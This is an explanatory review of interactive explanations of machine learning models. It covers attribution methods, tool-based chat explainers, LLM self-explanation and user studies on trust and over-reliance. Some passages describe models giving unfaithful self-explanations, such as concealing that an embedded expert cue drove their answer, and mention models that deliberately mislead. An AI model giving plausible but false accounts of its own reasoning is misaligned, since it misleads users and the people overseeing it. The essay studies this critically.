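# Interactive explanations from language models, their cost and their accuracy

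## What an interactive explanation is and how a language model produces one

Banks, hospitals and courts use machine learning models to help make decisions about people, and most of these models are too complex for anyone to see why they produced a particular result. Explainable AI is the research field that tries to explain these results. It usually produces a *static explanation*, which is given once in a fixed form, such as a chart, that the user can't ask questions about. An *interactive explanation* develops over several turns, guided by the user's questions. Large language models (the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT) made interactive explanations much easier to build because they can process and answer questions in everyday language. They can also write convincing replies that are false, which causes much of the difficulty in this subject.

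Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application and the applicant asks why. After getting an answer, she asks "would a higher income have changed it?", and then "did my postcode matter?" The bank's model is the *target model*, the model whose behaviour needs explaining. The *explainer* writes the answers, and can be a separate system or the target model itself. The target model could be a classifier, a program that takes the numbers and categories on the form and returns "accept" or "reject", or it could be a language model that reads the form as text. A method that needs little compute and gives dependable answers on a small classifier may do neither on a language model.

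### Feature attribution and counterfactuals

Without a conversation, the applicant would probably get a feature-importance chart, which has one bar for each item on the form. The longer the bar, the more heavily the item counted for or against her. Methods that compute these bars are called feature attribution methods, and the two best known are LIME and SHAP.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME. It makes many copies of the application with random items switched off, runs the target model on each copy, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving more influence to copies closer to the real application. The bars show the weights in that sum. LIME doesn't need access to the target model's internals, so it works on almost any model. But a weighted sum is a straight-line approximation, and Ribeiro and colleagues concede that it may not be able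 to explain the target model faithfully if the model is highly non-linear even near the case being explained.

SHAP comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It starts from the prediction the model would make on average, with nothing known about the applicant, and reveals her details one at a time. An item's SHAP value is the change in the expected prediction when that item becomes known. The order of revealing often affects the result, so SHAP averages over all possible orders. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the average chance of approval is 60%, that learning only her income brings it to 40%, that learning only her postcode brings it to 50%, and that learning both brings it to 20%. If income comes first, it accounts for 20 points and the postcode for another 20. If the postcode comes first, it accounts for 10 points and income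 for 30. The averages are 25 points for income and 15 for the postcode, which add up to the full drop of 40. In general, for a form with M items, the value of item i is

φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

where S runs over every set of items that leaves out i, and f(S) is the expected prediction when only the items in S are known. The number of sets doubles with each extra item, so in practice people approximate, and the common shortcuts assume that the items are independent of one another. Income and postcode plainly aren't. The shortcut is therefore at its shakiest on the two items this applicant wants to know about.

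A counterfactual explanation names a change to the input that would have changed the model's output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of an applicant who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 but would have been offered one at £45,000. Formally, the model returned score p because certain variables had certain values; if those variables had had other values and everything else had stayed constant, it would have returned p′. Ideally, the change is the smallest one that would produce the different output. Wachter and colleagues add that several different counterfactuals will often help more than the closest one alone, since some variables are much easier for the applicant to change than others.

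The chart partly answers "why", but it is little use for the applicant's other questions. A long bar for income doesn't show how much more she needed to earn, and a short bar for postcode doesn't show whether a different postcode would have changed the decision in a borderline case. A counterfactual about income would answer the income question, but a static explanation will include one only if somebody guesses in advance that she will ask.

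### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is *faithful* if it correctly reports what produced the output, and *plausible* if it convinces the reader. Suppose a bank's model rejected a loan application because of the applicant's postcode, but the explainer writes that her income was low for the size of the loan. She would very likely accept this plausible but unfaithful explanation, and might therefore not make a legitimate complaint about discrimination.

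In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) describe a common method that can produce plausible but unfaithful explanations. Developers attach a separate text generator to the target model and train it on explanations written by people. The generator learns to produce text that resembles a person's reasons, but nothing guarantees that the text matches what the target model computed. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that human ratings of explanations can only measure plausibility, because anyone who could judge an explanation's faithfulness by reading it would already understand the model and not need the explanation.

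Good results for users don't establish that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the target model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would do better with this system because they would distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, but every highlight would misrepresent what the model relied on. They call strict faithfulness a "unicorn" because an explanation simplifies, so it will be inaccurate somewhere. They would prefer to measure how faithful an explanation is for particular models and inputs.

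### Three ways to get an answer

If the target model is a language model, the most direct option is to ask it for an explanation of its own output, called a *self-explanation*. In *Rethinking Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models*, Singh, Inala and colleagues (2024) see a lot of promise in letting users ask questions like "Why didn't you answer with (A)?", but they put hallucinated (incorrect or baseless) explanations first among the problems. The loan case shows fairly clearly how these arise. The model answers "would a higher income have changed it?" as it produces any other text, by continuing from the application, the rejection and the question. It does not run the application again with a higher income, so its answer might well be right but is an untested prediction of the model's behaviour. Singh and colleagues consider explanations written after the answer especially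 prone to error. They add that reasoning written before the answer tends to be more faithful, though its faithfulness also varies.

A language model can also translate between the applicant and a set of analysis tools. It turns her question into a command, a tool such as LIME runs on the target model, and the system puts the result into words. This way, her question about income can lead to an actual rerun of the target model.

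A third kind of explainer works from the target model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. Developers train the explainer to describe these activations in words; activation oracles and natural language autoencoders are examples. In principle, this approach gets closer to the computation than the other two do. But the explainer still generates text, and may add details that the activations don't support. It also needs access to the target model's internals, so people who can reach the model only through a company's text interface can't use it.

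### TalkToModel, step by step

The tool-based design is the easiest to examine because each step leaves something to inspect. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard example, TalkToModel, which was built for classifiers that work on tables of data. Its three test datasets include German Credit, which contains data on loan applicants. In a user study, people answered questions about a diabetes classifier more accurately with TalkToModel than with a dashboard.

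**Parsing.** A language model translates the question into a command in a small formal language. "What are the three most important features for people older than thirty-five?" becomes `filter age greater than 35 and topk 3`. For an applicant whose record is number 89, and for a dataset with columns for income and postcode, the loan questions would come out roughly like this:

| Question | Command (shortened) | What the system computes |
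|---|---|---|
| "Why?" | `explain(record 89)` | How much each feature counted in this rejection |
| "Would a higher income have changed it?" | `cfe(record 89, 100)`, summary for income | A hundred counterfactuals, and the income changes among them |
| "Did my postcode matter?" | `important(record 89, postcode)` | The postcode's rank among the features |

Two other commands retrieve the last record and the last operation from the conversation, so the applicant can say "it" instead of repeating herself.

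The system's most visible errors are in parsing. With the best language model they tried, a fine-tuned T5, Slack and colleagues got a command identical to the correct one for 63.5% of the German Credit questions and 76.8% of the diabetes questions. The figure fell to 44.6% on credit questions that combined operations in ways absent from the training data. Exact match is a strict measure, since a slightly different command may still give a usable answer. But the system also blocks any token that would break the grammar, so every command it writes can run. If it misreads the applicant's question, she gets an answer to a different question and no error message. If the dataset has no postcode column, the grammar doesn't allow the word "postcode", so her last question can only be parsed as some other command.

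Even a well-formed command can answer a question the user didn't mean to ask. Someone who asks "Did my postcode matter?" might want the postcode's rank, or might mean "Would you have accepted me at another address?", which requires a rerun with a changed postcode and can have a different answer.

To run the command, the system applies a tool to the classifier. For "why" questions, it tries SHAP and four settings of LIME, adds random noise to the features that each ranks highest, and keeps the one whose top features move the prediction most. The choice of method can make a large difference. On German Credit, noise in the half of the features that SHAP ranked lowest moved the predictions by 3.0 on average, against 2.1 for the half it ranked highest, although the higher-ranked features should have moved them more. For LIME, the figures were around 0.8 for the lowest half and 3.9 for the highest.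 Automatic selection did about as well as the best single method or better on all three datasets, but its selection criterion is very close to the one used to evaluate it.

LIME has its own problem because it depends on a random sample of altered copies. Ribeiro and colleagues thought it fairly robust to sampling noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) disputes this and treats the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

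TalkToModel words its reply by inserting the results into ready-made sentences. Slack and colleagues chose templates over free text to prevent made-up answers, and on the whole this step is the safest. But the templates still involve some judgement. In one sample conversation about patients over thirty, body mass index has an average rank of 2.86 out of 8 features, and the reply describes it as "highly important", though a reader who saw only the rank might have chosen a milder phrase.

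### The same design for language models

TalkToModel uses a language model to explain a classifier. *InterroLang* (2023) applies the same design to BERT-type models, which are small language models that sort text into categories. The models it explains detect offensive tweets, answer yes/no questions and label turns in a dialogue. The parser correctly interpreted between 79% and 84% of the questions that study participants typed. When several readings of a question score highly, the system asks the user which one they meant. This should prevent some of the silent misreadings described above.

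These tools are harder to build for text than for tables, however. A program can raise the number in a table's income column, but changing a sentence so that the target model's label flips requires writing a new sentence. The counterfactual generator in *InterroLang* often failed to find any change that flipped the label. The system also offers written rationales, which come from a different model than the one they explain. In the simplest version, that second model gets the input text, the target model's label and an instruction to explain the label, but has no access to the target model's internal computation. This is very nearly the separate generator that Jacovi and Goldberg warned about, yet users rated the rationales highest on average among the types of explanation.

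*LLMCheckup* (Wang, Anikina and colleagues, 2024) uses one language model instead of two. The same model parses the user's request, does the original task, explains its own output and replies. The user can compare a self-explanation with attribution scores for the same input, or change the input and run it again. In the loan example, that would mean submitting a form with a higher income. Wang and colleagues split parsing into two prompts, one to choose the operation and one to fill in its details. On 119 test questions, this raised exact-match accuracy from 67% to 88% for their largest model. The lowest accuracy was 47%, for a very small model using the older parsing method. All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, and a current one would probably do much better. Wang and colleagues did not run a user study.

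*KnowThyself* (Prasai, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses language models for more of the work. One language model rewords the user's question, a router picks the tool whose description best matches the new wording, and the same language model then writes up the result. The tools include displays of attention (how strongly the model being studied links one word to another) and bias scores.

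This flexibility introduces new sources of error. The rewording can change the question's meaning. The router can choose the wrong tool, and Prasai and colleagues list better routing between overlapping tasks as future work. If the user gives no input, the system makes one up. For example, when asked how a model handles the word "she", it invents a sentence about someone named Maria who goes to the library. A loan applicant who asked about her postcode without pasting in her form could get an analysis of an invented application. The system also lacks the protection that Slack and colleagues built into the last step, because no template holds the final text to the tool's output. Prasai and colleagues report no evaluation, so it is unknown how often these errors occur.

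### Tokens and context

Language models read and write text in *tokens*, which are often words or parts of words. Companies that rent out models bill by the token, so the cost of an interactive explanation depends on how many tokens the model reads and writes. The *context* is all the text the model takes as input when it writes: its instructions, the loan application, and the conversation so far.

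A language model can process all the tokens of a given text in one pass, but it has to write one token at a time, with a new pass for each, because every new token depends on the ones before it. Providers usually charge more for a token the model writes than for one it reads.

The model rereads the earlier conversation each time it answers a new question. Suppose the application takes 1,000 tokens, each question 20 and each answer 200. The model reads 1,020 tokens for the first question, 1,240 for the second, which include the application and the first exchange, and 1,460 for the third. In total, it reads 3,720 tokens and writes 600. *Prompt caching*, storing the computation for text already read, avoids most of the repetition.

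When a language model uses a tool, it writes only a short command, which Wang and colleagues capped at 10 or 20 tokens, but the tool then has to run the target model many times. With 5,000 altered copies of an input, LIME took Ribeiro and colleagues under 3 seconds on a laptop for a classifier made of 1,000 decision trees, and around 10 minutes for an image-recognition network. If the target is a language model that reads a 1,000-token application, it would have to read up to five million tokens across 5,000 copies to produce one chart.

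## Why conversation might explain better than a fixed text

Answering follow-up questions takes more computation than producing one chart and gives the explainer more chances to be wrong, so it should offer some benefit in return. Supporters usually start from how people explain things to each other. A standard source on this is Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), which surveys more than 250 social science publications. Miller thinks most work in explainable AI relies on researchers' intuitions about what makes a good explanation, and that experts on a model are poorly placed to judge what will help a lay user.

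### How people explain things to each other

Miller's definition of explanation includes finding the causes, the resulting account, and the social process of conveying that knowledge until the listener understands. A feature-importance chart provides only the account.

People usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another. Miller calls the alternative the *foil*, and people often leave it unspoken. A loan applicant who asks "why did you reject me?" might mean "instead of accepting me", "instead of offering me a smaller loan" or "when you accepted my neighbour", and each needs a different answer. Miller illustrates this with an invented dialogue in which a user asks a program that labels pictures of insects and spiders why it chose "spider" instead of "beetle". The user is told that the animal has eight legs, and objects that an octopus can have eight legs too. The program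 replies that it can only classify arthropods. That reply corrects a misunderstanding about the whole system, which a chart of leg and wing counts probably wouldn't have done.

People also expect one or two causes rather than a full list, and the right ones depend on what the listener already knows. In an experiment Miller describes, participants read a police report about George, who had assaulted someone after a school fight, and then explained the assault to another person. They picked causes they thought the listener didn't know about, and gave different explanations to listeners with different background knowledge.

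Extra information can mislead people even when it is true. In another experiment, participants predicted a student's grades from his weekly study time, which was either 3 or 31 hours. Adding irrelevant facts about him made both sets of predictions less extreme. The effect disappeared when participants were told that the facts had been picked at random, which suggests people normally assume that whatever they are told is relevant. A chart with twenty bars may mislead readers in the same way, even if every bar is correct.

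This is a decent case for fitting an explanation to the listener, but a weaker case for conversation with a machine. A designer could guess the most common foil and show only two bars. Miller also notes that the questions and answers don't have to be verbal, so clicking on part of a picture could be a question.

The same research also found that people tend to prefer simple explanations. In one set of experiments, they chose a single cause unless the more complicated explanation was considerably more likely. Miller suggests that a system built to win trust might do better with simpler explanations than with more likely ones. An explainer that is good at adapting to its listener will be good at sounding plausible, but that skill does not make its explanations faithful.

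### What practitioners asked for

The evidence that people want conversational explanations from machine learning models comes mainly from interviews. In *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue*, Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues (2022) interviewed 26 people who regularly used explanation methods such as LIME and SHAP, for half an hour each. Fourteen were doctors who also did research and worked with models that diagnose diseases. The other twelve were policy researchers who studied models for financial decisions such as loan approvals. Eleven of the 26 said they understood the technical details of LIME, and nobody understood the inner workings of any other method.

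The interviewers asked what other features explanations would need before people could comfortably use them in their daily work. Twenty-four brought up some form of interactive dialogue themselves. The interviewers then asked the other two whether they would prefer a single explanation or a dialogue, and one of them chose the dialogue. Interviewees agreed on these requirements for such a system:

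| What the system should do | Number who agreed, out of 26 |
|---|---|
| Spare users from learning and writing commands | 24 |
| Describe how accurate each explanation is | 24 |
| Keep the context and allow follow-up questions | 23 |
| Answer in real time | 21 |
| Decide which explanation method to run | 17 |

Only the third requirement is about conversation. A well-designed dashboard could let people get explanations without writing code, and a static chart could include an accuracy estimate. Twenty-four people disliked not knowing how accurate their explanations were, and one described constantly worrying about using an incorrect explanation. Dialogue doesn't solve that problem. Lakkaraju and colleagues note that rerunning an explanation method can give a different result, so a user who asks the same question twice might get two different rankings, stated with equal confidence.

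The interviewees were also comparing tools they knew with a system they had to imagine. Lakkaraju and colleagues describe no trial of a dialogue system, and an imagined system never misreads a question, which TalkToModel sometimes did. Many interviewees pictured the model as a colleague they could ask to explain a decision. But a doctor could enjoy talking to such a colleague and still make as many wrong diagnoses as before. To measure a benefit, researchers have to compare how well people do a task with and without the conversation.

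The interviews are better evidence about the faults of existing tools. People who use LIME every week know what they can't do with it, and when 26 of them nearly all agree, that is hard to dismiss. It is less clear how far their views generalize. None of the interviewees took part as a patient or a loan applicant, and they discussed diagnosis and loan models, not language models explaining themselves.

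### The case for using language models

Singh and colleagues make the argument for language models, but they cite these same interviews as evidence of demand, so the two papers are not independent evidence of it. They add that users can fit an explanation to their needs by asking follow-up questions or looking at related examples. They also argue that interaction divides the work into many calls to a language model, each of which can be audited separately.

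The second argument depends on what the calls produce, because dividing an explanation into parts helps only when each part can be checked against something. In a tool-based system, an auditor can compare the command with the user's question, and the final wording with the tool's result. If a language model answers three questions about its own decision, the auditor has nothing to compare the answers with.

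Their warning about hallucination matters here because flexible prose can easily depart from the evidence. They also warn that even one token takes a noticeable amount of computation.

Singh and colleagues are also sceptical of the evidence that interviews provide. They write that simply collecting people's judgements of explanations is "not particularly useful", since an explanation that people rate well may not lead to better results in practice. They would prefer to test whether an explanation improves outcomes in real use.

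### Agentic interpretability

In the systems discussed so far, the user asks and the explainer answers. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, want the language model to take more of the initiative. Their proposal, from Google DeepMind, has three components:

- **Proactive assistance.** The model offers clarifications and suggests things to explore without waiting for a question.
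- **Multi-turn interaction.** The user builds up an understanding over a long exchange, with room to go back and correct it.
- **A mutual mental model.** The language model keeps track of what the user knows and has misunderstood, and the user develops a better picture of how the language model behaves.

A model that explains through conversation can be compared to a good teacher, who judges a lesson by whether the student understood it. Kim and colleagues borrow the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people learn most from tasks slightly beyond what they can do alone. They imagine a chess program that has found a strategy unknown to human players. The program detects that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play, and sets puzzles at that level. Kim and colleagues present this and their other examples as hypothetical, so the paper proposes a research programme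 but doesn't show that the method works.

They concede that a conversation is an inefficient way to get a complete account of a model and may miss important behaviour, because it covers only what the participants happen to raise. The method also needs a cooperative model. If a model deliberately misleads people, they think methods that inspect its internals are probably a better fit, especially in safety-critical uses. They suggest that researchers could also question a model while altering its internals, and look for contradictions between its explanations and the alterations. But their general optimism depends on a judgement, made in June 2025, that most advanced models did not consistently show severe, overt deception.

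#### When the user is part of the method

Conversational explanations are also harder to evaluate than fixed ones. Researchers can show the same chart to a hundred people, but in a conversation the user's replies determine what the explainer does next, which Kim and colleagues call "human-entangled-in-the-loop". Suppose one applicant asks about her income, another asks about his postcode, and she then predicts the model's decisions better than he does. The explainer may have helped her more, or she may have asked a better question. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) raises the same difficulty and adds that the variety of possible conversations between user and model makes systematic benchmarking hard.

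Kim and colleagues propose measuring what the user can do after the conversation. The user sees new inputs and guesses a property that depends on the input and the model's output, such as whether the model rejected an application. The score is the share of correct guesses. If the true value isn't available, researchers can measure performance on a practical task instead, for example by checking whether a chess player's rating improves.

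Users' questions shape the explanations they get in conversation, just as students' questions shape their lessons. Researchers can still assign classes at random to two teaching methods and compare the exam results. With enough people, differences in the questions they ask should roughly average out. Similar experiments on conversation are possible, though noisier and more expensive than experiments on fixed texts.

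Kim and colleagues propose letting language models play the user to save money during development. That may be a reasonable way to find obvious faults, but a simulated applicant may already know much of what the explainer knows, and may not get confused where a real one would.

Another complaint is that a conversation leaves nothing for other people to examine, whereas a chart can go into a report for colleagues to criticise. Kim and colleagues respond that the model can write a summary at the end, like the minutes of a meeting, and that people can help revise it. This only partly answers the complaint, because a summary covers what one user asked, and if the same model writes it, it can repeat any false explanation from the conversation. The full transcript, with the exact inputs, would be more useful because a colleague could ask the same questions again.

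### Can a language model explain itself at all?

Kim and colleagues admit that models have little understanding of why they sometimes do well and sometimes don't. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) had already drawn a much harsher conclusion from this weakness. When a user asks why a model produced an output, the model runs again and generates text that suits the request, without examining how it computed the first output. Asking for the answer and the explanation in one prompt may improve the answer, but in Sarkar's view it doesn't connect the explanation to the process. He calls such text an "exoplanation" because it comes from outside the process it is supposed to explain.

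Sarkar's example is the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it replied that it was and that he could find it in legal databases. Strictly speaking, that reply is a false statement about the world, not an explanation of an output. It still counts against interactive explanations, because the lawyer asked follow-up questions and the answers made him more confident in the original mistake.

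Sarkar is clearly right that a self-explanation comes from a further run of the model. His stronger claim, that the explanation can't reflect the original process, assumes that the second run has no access to information about the first, which isn't obviously true in an ordinary chat. Before it explains a rejection, the model either processes the loan form and its own decision again or loads the stored results, so it has essentially the same activations for that text as before. Some traces of the original computation are therefore available, but experiments are needed to determine whether the model uses them.

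The experiments so far are hard to interpret. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which researchers planted a concept directly in a model's activations. The model could sometimes report the concept accurately, but it did so inconsistently, and other self-reports were confabulations, specific claims that read like observations but were false. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) think the test shows less than it seems to. They added trials that pushed the model towards a concept through the prompt, without changing its activations. Four open-weight models often mistook these for planted concepts, so they may only have been detecting that something was unusual. Even if a model can notice a planted concept, that doesn't show it can explain a decision, such as why an applicant was refused a loan.

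In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) studied something closer to an ordinary explanation. Small open models answered multiple-choice questions that came with a sentence in which a "domain expert" endorsed a wrong option. In three models, the sentence made that wrong answer 64 to 68 percentage points more common. But when asked why they had chosen it, three of the four models gave the expert as the reason in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4%.

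In practice, this strongly supports Sarkar, because a user who relied on those explanations would have missed the real cause. But it doesn't prove that the second run had no access to that cause, since a model could use information without mentioning it. Eftekharizadeh therefore looked for signs of access in the models' internals. Several measurements looked promising, but in the three main models none held up against suitable controls. One measurement on the fourth model did, though uneven interventions make that result hard to interpret. Eftekharizadeh concludes that access is "not established", which is a weaker claim than Sarkar's "cannot".

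Some defenders of self-explanations reply that people can't describe their own mechanisms either. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) argues that a person who explains a remark doesn't report neural activity, and that language models explain themselves at the same level of content. Sarkar agrees about people, but the comparison doesn't make self-explanations evidence of mechanism, because psychologists have found that people often invent explanations of their own behaviour too.

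#### What the objection leaves open

Suppose a language model rejects an application and then writes, "with an income of £45,000, you would have been accepted." Someone can test this prediction by resubmitting the application with that income, and whether it is right doesn't depend on how the model came to write it. Sarkar's argument refutes the claim that such a sentence describes the model's mechanism, but not the claim that it predicts the model's behaviour. The behavioural tests discussed later measure how often such predictions are correct.

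Sarkar's own examples support this. He counts LIME among the genuine explanations that are grounded in a model's processes, but LIME doesn't use the model's internals either. It differs from a self-explanation because it runs the model on altered inputs, and a self-explanation would gain much of the same credibility if someone tested its predictions.

An explanation can predict a model's decisions well and still be wrong about their cause. Suppose a lender's model decides by postcode alone, in a city where income and postcode are closely related. "Your income was too low" would correctly predict most rejections, and an applicant would find the mistake only by changing her income while keeping her address the same. A reliable prediction is enough if she only wants to know whether a pay rise will get her the loan, but she needs to know the real cause if she suspects discrimination.

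Sarkar recommends that a system asked to explain its output should state that it can't explain its own behaviour, then offer arguments for and against the output to help the user think critically. That is a sensible reply to a rejected applicant who asks "why did you reject me?" It is too cautious if she asks "would a higher income have changed it?", because the system could run her form again with the higher income and give her the result.

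## Experiments that compare conversation with static explanations

Researchers test whether follow-up answers help by letting some people converse with an explanation system and giving others a dashboard or a fixed text, then setting everyone the same task. In nearly all of these experiments, the target model is either an image classifier or a small model that works on tables of data, and a separate system explains it. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about language models that explain their own answers. Conversation helped most when people had to look something up, and least when they had to notice that the target model was wrong.

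### Looking up facts about a classifier

TalkToModel, the system that turns questions into commands for analysis tools, showed the largest benefit. Slack and colleagues compared it with explainerdashboard, a popular open-source dashboard that can run similar analyses, and used both to explain a classifier that predicts diabetes. The participants were 45 healthcare workers, nearly all with no training in machine learning, and 13 people with at least graduate-level training in it. Each person answered five multiple-choice questions with one system and five similar questions with the other, in random order. One question was whether glucose mattered more than age for the prediction on record 49. People who couldn't find an answer could choose "could not determine".

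| Group | System | Questions answered | Correct, of those answered | Correct, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare workers | Dashboard | 74.7% | 66.1% | 49% |
| Healthcare workers | TalkToModel | 86.2% | 91.8% | 79% |
| Machine learning group | Dashboard | 73.8% | 62.5% | 46% |
| Machine learning group | TalkToModel | 93.9% | 100% | 94% |

The last column is the product of the two before it. TalkToModel was also faster, with a median of 76 seconds per question against 159 for the dashboard. Participants typed more than 1,000 messages, and Slack and colleagues count only six that the system failed to resolve in conversation. This failure rate is much lower than the parser's exact-match score would suggest, perhaps partly because people could rephrase.

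These are big differences, but the task was to find facts. Almost half of the mistakes with the dashboard were on two questions about the most important features for a single patient. To answer them, a user had to open the right tab, select the right patient and rank the features. With TalkToModel, the user could type the question. A better-designed dashboard might have closed some of the gap.

The questions also suited the system, since Slack and colleagues chose ones that both interfaces could answer. A participant could get all ten right by copying the tools' output, without having to decide whether to believe the classifier's diagnosis.

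Participants in the machine learning group correctly answered every question they attempted with TalkToModel, but only 54% said they would be more likely to use it than the dashboard in future. One participant said they would almost always rather look at the data than get an answer within seconds.

### Understanding explanations of images

*May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (Zhang, Yang and Li, 2023) tested whether conversation helps people understand an explanation they have already seen. The 120 participants were students and staff at a university, and the models being explained were three image classifiers that labelled between 56.5% and 84.1% of test pictures correctly. Some participants saw explanations from LIME, which outlined the regions of a picture that supported the label, and others saw explanations from Grad-CAM, which coloured those regions as a heatmap.

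In the test, all three classifiers gave the same label to each of five pictures, and only their explanations differed. Participants had to choose the classifier that would be most accurate on new pictures, so a random guess would be right a third of the time. Half of them then discussed one further example in a text chat. They thought they were talking to an AI system, but a human expert wrote the replies. The other half spent 15 minutes, the average length of a chat, rereading the static explanation. Everyone then took the same test again.

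Two years later, *Conversational Explanations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the expert with a real model, EMCEE. EMCEE is a version of LLaVA-1.5, a language model that also accepts images, trained further on conversations it had generated itself. Before each round of training, a second model removed replies it classed as false. This second model was right on 79.5% of its test sentences, so some false replies probably remained. Of the 60 participants, 20 talked to EMCEE, 20 talked to the original LLaVA-1.5, and 20 reread the explanation. The table shows the share of correct choices before and after.

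| Explanation | Human expert, 2023 | Rereading, 2023 | EMCEE, 2025 | LLaVA-1.5, 2025 | Rereading, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.38 → 0.53 | 0.37 → 0.40 | 0.36 → 0.52 | 0.36 → 0.44 | 0.36 → 0.32 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.82 → 0.92 | 0.81 → 0.79 | 0.80 → 0.92 | 0.76 → 0.84 | 0.80 → 0.84 |
| Integrated Gradients | not tested | not tested | 0.20 → 0.44 | 0.24 → 0.28 | 0.20 → 0.24 |
| SHAP | not tested | not tested | 0.48 → 0.80 | 0.48 → 0.60 | 0.44 → 0.48 |

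People who talked to the human expert improved on both kinds of explanation, while people who reread hardly changed. There were only five pictures, so the LIME gain of 0.15 is about three-quarters of one extra correct choice per person. After the conversation, the LIME group was still wrong almost half the time.

The 2025 experiment split each group of 20 over four explanation methods, so each group's result for a single method comes from about five people. This applies to EMCEE's gains on LIME and Grad-CAM, which look almost identical to the human expert's. One extra correct choice by one person changes a result by 0.04, so several of the smaller changes in the table amount to one or two choices. The averages over all four methods are more reliable. Choices improved by 0.21 with EMCEE, 0.08 with LLaVA-1.5 and 0.02 with rereading. The difference in improvement between groups was statistically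 significant (p = 0.007).

It is less clear what participants learned. In both experiments, the researchers picked pictures for which the better classifier had the more sensible explanation. The right choice was generally the classifier that relied on several distinctive parts of the animal and ignored the background. An expert could teach that rule in a sentence, and anyone who learned it would do better on the test without knowing much more about the classifiers. Neither experiment included misleading explanations, so the results also don't show whether people could have recognised one.

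#### Trust rose even when some answers were false

Conversation also increased people's trust in the explanation methods. Among people who talked with the human expert, average trust rose from 4.15 to 4.92 on a seven-point scale for LIME and from 4.40 to 5.19 for Grad-CAM. It hardly changed among people who reread the static explanations. Zhang and colleagues say they did not examine whether this trust was misplaced.

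Three annotators checked 30 of EMCEE's answers and rated 80% to 87% of them factually correct, depending on the type of question. Participants in the two chat groups each asked about nine questions, so a typical EMCEE conversation probably contained one or two false answers. Trust still rose by 0.65 to 1.10 points across the four explanation methods. The annotators rated only 70% to 77% of LLaVA-1.5's answers correct, and trust rose for three methods and stayed level for the fourth.

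Increases in trust are common in this research. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), for example, found much higher trust among people who used interactive counterfactuals than among those who got static explanations, but it also relied on participants' own reports. More trust in an explainer that is sometimes wrong is an improvement only if people can tell when not to trust it.

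### Deciding whether to follow a loan model's advice

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) compared conversational explanations with static ones. Its 306 participants judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, using eleven facts about each applicant, such as income and credit history. For each applicant, participants first decided alone, then saw the target model's advice and could change their decision. By design, the advice was right for seven applicants and wrong for three.

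The five groups had 61 or 62 people each. The first got the advice with no explanation. The second had a dashboard with five explanation methods, including SHAP, counterfactuals and a tool that reran the model on an altered application. The third got the same methods through a chat in which users picked questions from buttons and menus. The fourth group's chat also compared the explanations with the facts the person had relied on. For the fifth group, GPT-4 agents interpreted typed questions, ran the explanation methods and put the results into words.

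| | No explanation | Dashboard | Menu chat | Menu chat with feedback | GPT-4 chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average time in minutes | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |
| Final decisions that were correct | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Final decisions that matched the advice | 74% | 86% | 89% | 85% | 89% |
| Wrong first decisions changed after correct advice | 35% | 50% | 60% | 52% | 48% |
| Correct first decisions kept after wrong advice | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |

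The last row shows *over-reliance*, which means following a system's advice when it is wrong. When people who had started with the right answer received wrong advice, they kept their answer 57% of the time with no explanation, 29% with the dashboard, and 11% with the GPT-4 chat. All four explanation groups did significantly worse than the group with no explanation, and the GPT-4 group also did significantly worse than the dashboard group. Each person saw only three pieces of wrong advice, so individual scores are crude, but the differences between groups are large.

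Most of the drop came with the dashboard, before anyone had a conversation. The menu chats were slightly worse than the dashboard, but the difference was not significant. The result is therefore evidence against explanations in general as well as against conversation.

The GPT-4 group took almost three times as long as the group with no explanation but made correct decisions about as often. The accuracy differences between the five groups were not statistically significant.

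The accuracy figures also show that people were poor at telling good advice from bad. Someone who followed all of the advice would have been right 70% of the time, more often than any group was. The GPT-4 group rejected the advice in 11% of decisions and was right 63% of the time, so it must have rejected correct advice in about 9% of decisions and wrong advice in only about 2%. This means the group followed about 87% of the correct advice and 93% of the wrong advice. By the same calculation, people with no explanation followed about 76% of the correct advice and 70% of the wrong advice, so they were only slightly better at telling the two apart.

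One result favours conversation. People with the menu chat changed a wrong first decision after correct advice 60% of the time, compared with 35% for people with no explanation. He et al. treat this as significant, but the overall test for this measure gave p = 0.026, which misses the stricter-than-usual threshold of 0.0125 they had set because they were testing four hypotheses.

#### Understanding and trust

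According to the paper's abstract, the conversational interface can produce better understanding and higher trust than the dashboard. The statistical tests give this little support. On questionnaires about understanding, the dashboard and menu chats did not differ significantly. On one of three trust scales, which measured how understandable and predictable people found the system, these groups scored higher than people who received no explanation, but the dashboard and menu chats again did not differ significantly.

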